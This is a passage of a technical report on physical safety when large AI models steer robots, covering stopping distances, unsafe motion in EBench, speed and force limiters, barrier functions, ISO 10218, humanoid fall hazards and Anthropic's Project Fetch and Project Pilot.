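These speedups are small compared with what a frontier model would need. Shi and colleagues reduced the number of parameters by a factor of 44, but the robot got its actions only 3.3 times as fast. A call to GPT-6 Astra takes 18.56 seconds and would have to be about 170 times as fast to match the 110 milliseconds of the six-layer π0. OpenAI has also not released the parameters needed to start such a compression.

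## Physical safety when a large model moves the robot

When a model's output moves an arm or a whole robot, a wrong command can break something or injure someone before the model receives its next image, whereas a wrong answer on a screen has no physical effect until somebody acts on it.

### Stopping distance

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment in which one team told its robot dog to walk at one meter per second for five seconds while another team was sitting at a table less than five meters away. The organizer grabbed the robot and switched it off before it did any damage. People miscalculated the distance in this case, but a model that issues long commands between observations can make the same kind of mistake.

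If a robot moves at speed *v*, nothing reacts for a time *t*, and the robot then brakes with deceleration *a*, it travels

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The table assumes a deceleration of 2 m/s². The delays represent a fast onboard sensor, a typical GPT-6 Astra command in EBench, and one average call to that model if the robot keeps moving during the call.

| Delay before braking | Distance at 1 m/s | Distance at 0.25 m/s |
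|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.35 m | 0.04 m |
| 1.6 s | 1.85 m | 0.42 m |
| 18.56 s | 18.8 m | 4.7 m |

Moving at a quarter of the speed cuts the braking distance to a sixteenth, but it cuts the distance covered before braking starts only to a quarter. With a slow model, nearly all of the stopping distance comes from that delay, so something faster has to trigger the stop. At the higher speed, the fast sensor and the brakes need 0.6 seconds to stop the robot, and someone walking toward it at 1.5 m/s covers another 0.9 m in that time.

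Reacting quickly doesn't help if the model misjudges what it sees. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 steered a real robot dog using a crosshair drawn on its camera image. The model recognized a small trash can to the left of the crosshair and concluded that the way was clear. The robot walked into the can, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of meters. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, saw its target reflected in a glass door and steered the robot toward the glass until people stopped it.

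### Unsafe motion in EBench

Yao and colleagues examined how safely GPT-6 Astra moved the robot in its 510 EBench episodes under direct control. They counted a grip loss whenever the fingers had closed on an object and then closed further while the gripper was still commanded to hold. They found 811 grip losses across 333 episodes. Some happened while the model was deliberately testing a grasp, but the other 469 happened outside such tests. The robot was lifting or carrying the object in 16 of the 20 cases sampled from those 469.

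Other hazards came from commands that didn't account for the robot's surroundings. A bowl slipped from the left gripper while the right hand opened the dishwasher. After an apple fell out of reach, the model kept commanding positions under the table and behind the robot's base. A jar and a spoon struck the edge of the table. Yao and colleagues give these as examples and don't report how often each problem occurred.

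Yao and colleagues measured how fast the robot moved. The model chose the target poses and the time allowed to reach each one, and the resulting joint movements could be very fast. For comparison, they also measured the segments that the trained policy π0.5 executed when GPT-6 Astra could call it for help.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra, direct control | π0.5, when called |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a wrist turn of at least 90° within 0.8 s | 31 | 0 |
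| Episodes with a joint faster than about 138° per second | 169 | 59 |
| Wrist speed exceeded in 1 percent of measurements | 84° per second | 77° per second |

The two controllers look similar except in their rarest movements, which are the ones that matter for safety. The comparison is not entirely fair to GPT-6 Astra, because π0.5 moved the robot only when GPT-6 Astra handed it control. Most of the sudden wrist turns repositioned the hand for a new approach, and GPT-6 Astra may have done more of that repositioning itself. There are also no matching figures for how often π0.5 dropped objects. Still, a speed limit in the harness would have prevented the fast turns without changing the model.

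### Protections below the model

A speed limiter makes a fast movement take longer. If the wrist is limited to 45 degrees per second, a 90-degree turn takes at least two seconds, even if the model's command was faster. A force limiter can use the motor controller's spring-like behavior by restricting how far the target position gets ahead of the measured position. At a stiffness of 20 newtons per millimeter, capping that gap at 1 mm limits the force to about 20 newtons.

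A collision check tests a movement before the robot makes it. Software places a geometric model of the arm at closely spaced points along the path and rejects the path if the model overlaps with the table, the shelf or the other arm. The check is reliable only if the software's map of the room is accurate.

Barrier functions allow motion near a hazard but restrict it more tightly as the hazard gets closer. An engineer chooses a function *h* of the robot's state *x* that is positive or zero whenever the state is safe. The control command *u* must then satisfy

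$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where the dot denotes the rate of change and *α* is a positive constant. The margin *h* can shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. If the model's command breaks the condition, a filter replaces it with the closest command that satisfies it.

Suppose *h* is the distance to a person minus half a meter, and *α* is 2 per second. The robot may approach at up to 2 m/s from 1.5 m away, at 0.4 m/s from 0.7 m, and not at all from 0.5 m. If the model outputs a command of 1 m/s at 0.7 m, the filter cuts the speed to 0.4 m/s. This works only if the filter checks the speed limit continually. A robot that starts 1.5 m away, passes the check once and then moves at 1 m/s for 1.6 seconds will hit the person. The filter also needs an accurate distance, and it can't stop the person from walking into the robot.

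*Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (Yu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) applies the same mathematics to overlapping a VLA's computation with the robot's movement. Its method, FreeBar, uses a barrier to make each new action chunk agree with the actions the robot is already carrying out. At every flow-matching step, FreeBar measures the disagreement and corrects the chunk just enough to shrink it at a required rate. The constraint is strict for the actions the robot will execute during the computation, weaker for the next few, and absent for the most distant ones.

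Real-time chunking has the same goal but needs more computation. FreeBar works directly with the difference between the two chunks, which cut computing time per chunk by more than 45 percent. In the Kinetix simulations with a four-step delay, naive overlap succeeded 49 percent of the time, real-time chunking 61 percent and FreeBar 68 percent. With 100 trials per result, FreeBar's lead over real-time chunking could be due to chance. The gap was larger in a test with a real conveyor belt and π0.5, where FreeBar averaged 75 percent and real-time chunking 56 percent across several settings of each method.

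FreeBar makes motion consistent, but not necessarily safe. If the old chunk is carrying the gripper toward somebody's hand, FreeBar keeps the start of the new chunk on the same course. Yu and colleagues also state that their method lacks the formal guarantee of a true barrier function, and they cap the correction for numerical stability. A robot using FreeBar would still need a separate barrier based on its distance from people.

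### What ISO 10218 requires

A new edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, appeared in February 2025. It lists safety functions and assigns each a default level of reliability, as IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains. Every application needs an emergency stop and a protective stop, which halts hazardous motion when a device such as a light curtain detects someone. It also needs a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 250 mm per second or less. Designers may depart from the default levels if they do a more thorough risk assessment.

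Robots that work without a fence may touch people, so the standard limits force and pressure. It distinguishes between trapping a person's hand against something and pushing their arm aside. Pressure matters most for sharp edges, and total force for broad or padded surfaces. The requirements are lighter for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard.

Since September 7, 2026, robot makers who follow the standard have been legally presumed to meet the corresponding safety requirements of EU machinery law. Following it is voluntary, according to its Slovenian edition, SIST's *Robotics* (2025).

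For the stricter safety functions, such as the protective stop, one accepted minimum requirement is a probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, according to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*. That limit equals about one dangerous failure in 257 years of continuous operation.

A success rate doesn't measure safety. A trial counts as a success if the robot picks up the cup, even if its wrist swings past someone's face on the way, and as a failure if the robot stops safely short of the cup. An average also hides rare events, as the EBench speeds show.

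Another problem is the amount of testing needed to show that a system is safe. If a system runs for *N* hours without a dangerous failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*N* per hour. Showing a rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour this way would take 6.8 million hours, or about nine months for a thousand robots running continuously. The EBench episodes add up to at most 24 hours of robot time. Even with no dangerous motion in any of them, they could have ruled out only rates above roughly one dangerous event in eight hours. The evidence would also apply only to the tested version of the model in similar surroundings.

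Manufacturers can instead calculate the reliability of a safety function from the known failure rates of its components, and can duplicate the critical components. The required reliability figure applies to these safety functions, so a learned controller may choose the robot's movements as long as a separate system can reliably slow or stop the robot.

The standard does not cover the household robot that puts cups on a shelf. Its first part excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, according to ISO's summary, *Robotics* (2025). The part on complete installations also excludes the mobility of arms on mobile platforms (ISO, 2025).

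### People near walking humanoids

Stopping the motors makes an arm bolted to a bench much less dangerous, but it makes a walking humanoid fall over. Brooks explains that current humanoids keep their balance with powerful motors that pump energy into the body whenever it becomes unstable. If the robot falls anyway, that energy is still in its legs, which can strike anyone nearby. When a reader suggested cutting the power during a fall, Brooks replied that the limbs would keep moving "like an axe falling on you".

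Small humanoids that seem harmless are a poor guide to the danger of larger ones. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass, so its limbs carry eight times the energy at the same speed. If it simply topples, the fall releases 16 times the energy, because its center of gravity also starts twice as high. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 meters away from a full-size walking robot. He doesn't expect such robots to be certified for areas shared with people until somebody designs a safer way for them to walk.

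A commenter, apparently from the makers of the humanoid Digit, replied that companies can keep people out of the robot's work area, as they do with other industrial robots. That is reasonable for a warehouse, but it removes the main argument for the human shape, which is that the robot can share rooms with people. A better language model would do little to reduce this hazard, because it comes from the robot's weight and the way it balances.

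### Project Fetch and Project Pilot

Anthropic has measured how well its models can help people operate robots and how well they can operate robots alone. In August 2025, eight employees with little robotics experience formed two teams and tried to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both teams completed, and its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. With only two teams, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

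In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher connected the laptop and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model averaged under 10 minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. It failed to bring back the ball because it could not correct the ball's path precisely enough. Ilie and colleagues attribute the progress to general scaling and say that Anthropic made no concerted effort to improve robotics, which fits Hausman's version of the Bitter Lesson.

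Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested whether models could program a drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, divided the job into mapping the office, locating the drone, navigating, detecting the person and following them. It compared 15 models with solutions its staff had written with the help of coding agents. The models wrote programs because, when they steered the drone step by step, they did so badly and too slowly to follow anyone, according to *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding*, a post by the benchmark's creators.

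Claude Fable 5 did best. On each task except mapping, its best of ten simulated runs matched or beat the reference solution, but its average did so on only three of the five tasks. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than the reference program did, but it also flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. A collision check based on the model's own map would have allowed that flight, so collision protection needs its own sensor.

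Speed limits and barrier functions can't address most of the risk in this project. A drone may follow someone through a building against their will while keeping a safe distance the whole time. Anthropic and Andon Labs expect pressure, as models become reliable, to "treat human oversight as a cost rather than a safeguard". People who approve every command slow the robot down, and they can miss an error like the one that sent the robot dog toward the table.

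### Guarantees and the Bitter Lesson

The weak reading of the Bitter Lesson concerns which methods perform best in the long run, whereas a protective layer limits the harm when the best available method fails. The layer can also use knowledge that applies to every task, such as the robot's mass, its braking distance, and the force a trapped hand can withstand. Leslie Kaelbling's argument for keeping mathematical models where safety is at stake is therefore compatible with learning everything above that layer.

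The usefulness of built-in safety limits is evidence against the strong reading of the Bitter Lesson, which holds that built-in knowledge is useless. But these limits can also block useful actions. A rule against all contact would prevent a robot from wiping a table, and a low force limit can stop it from pushing in a tight plug. As models improve, such limits will block more movements that would have been harmless, and companies will want to loosen them.

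The design of the layer can reduce that drawback. Bagherieh and colleagues found that hand-built grasping routines limited the performance of strong models, partly by hiding what had gone wrong. A limiter that changes commands without reporting it could do the same. In one EBench episode, the arm stopped 10.7 cm below the height that GPT-6 Astra had commanded, and the harness reported no error. The model apparently detected the difference from the measured position and moved the arm back to a reachable pose. If a limiter reported each intervention, the model would not have to infer it from position measurements.

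Learning can also improve the safety layer itself, for example by recognizing people more reliably. A learned detector then becomes part of the safety function and needs its own evidence of reliability. Large fleets could eventually supply the millions of operating hours required, but a company that updates its model every few months would have to show that hours from earlier versions are still valid evidence for the new one.
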